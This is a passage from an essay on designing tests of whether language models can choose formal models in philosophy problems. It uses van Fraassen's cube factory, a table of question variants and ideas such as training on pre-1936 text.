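We learn little from a mathematics exam about where a reasoner stops being reliable, because the examiner has usually already chosen the formal model. A problem in formal philosophy can require the reasoner both to choose a model and to calculate with it. A tester can therefore keep the subject and the arithmetic almost the same and change only how much of the choice is left to the reasoner.

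The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory would be a good example. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and the problem is to find the probability that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less. If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with half-metre sides has faces of 1/4 of a square metre and a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre, so the answer is 1/4 if every face area is equally likely and 1/8 if every volume is.

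| What the question supplies | What the reasoner has to do | How to mark the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every side length is equally likely | Calculate 1/2 | By program |
| Every volume is equally likely | Calculate 1/8 | By program |
| Only the maximum size | Notice that the answer depends on a missing assumption | Against a short answer key |
| A worker sets the side length by spinning a dial marked in centimetres | Choose lengths over volumes and explain why | By people, who should mostly agree |
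| The Sleeping Beauty story | Choose between formal models that both have serious defenders | No agreed way |

A real test would need many problems of each kind, with unfamiliar stories. If a language model did well on the first two rows and then answered 1/2 to the third without comment, it would be reliable only when the examiner supplied the formal model. Success on the fourth row would be better evidence for premise 4 than proving another hard theorem, because the language model would have to choose the formal model itself. Going from the fourth row to the fifth would still require trust, but much less than going from number theory to ethics.

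A model can also choose against its own calculations, as Grok 4 did in the $1,001 version of Newcomb's problem. A test of arithmetic alone would have missed this mistake, and so would a survey that recorded only the model's choice.

Researchers could apply Shulman's idea of testing systems on history by training a language model only on text from before 1936 and asking it for an exact definition of a computable function. They could then check by proof whether its definition picks out the same functions as Turing's. However, there may be too little text from that period to train a strong language model. Philosophers and mathematicians have also settled only some choices of formal model, probably the easier ones, so a good result would be weaker evidence about the choices that are still open.
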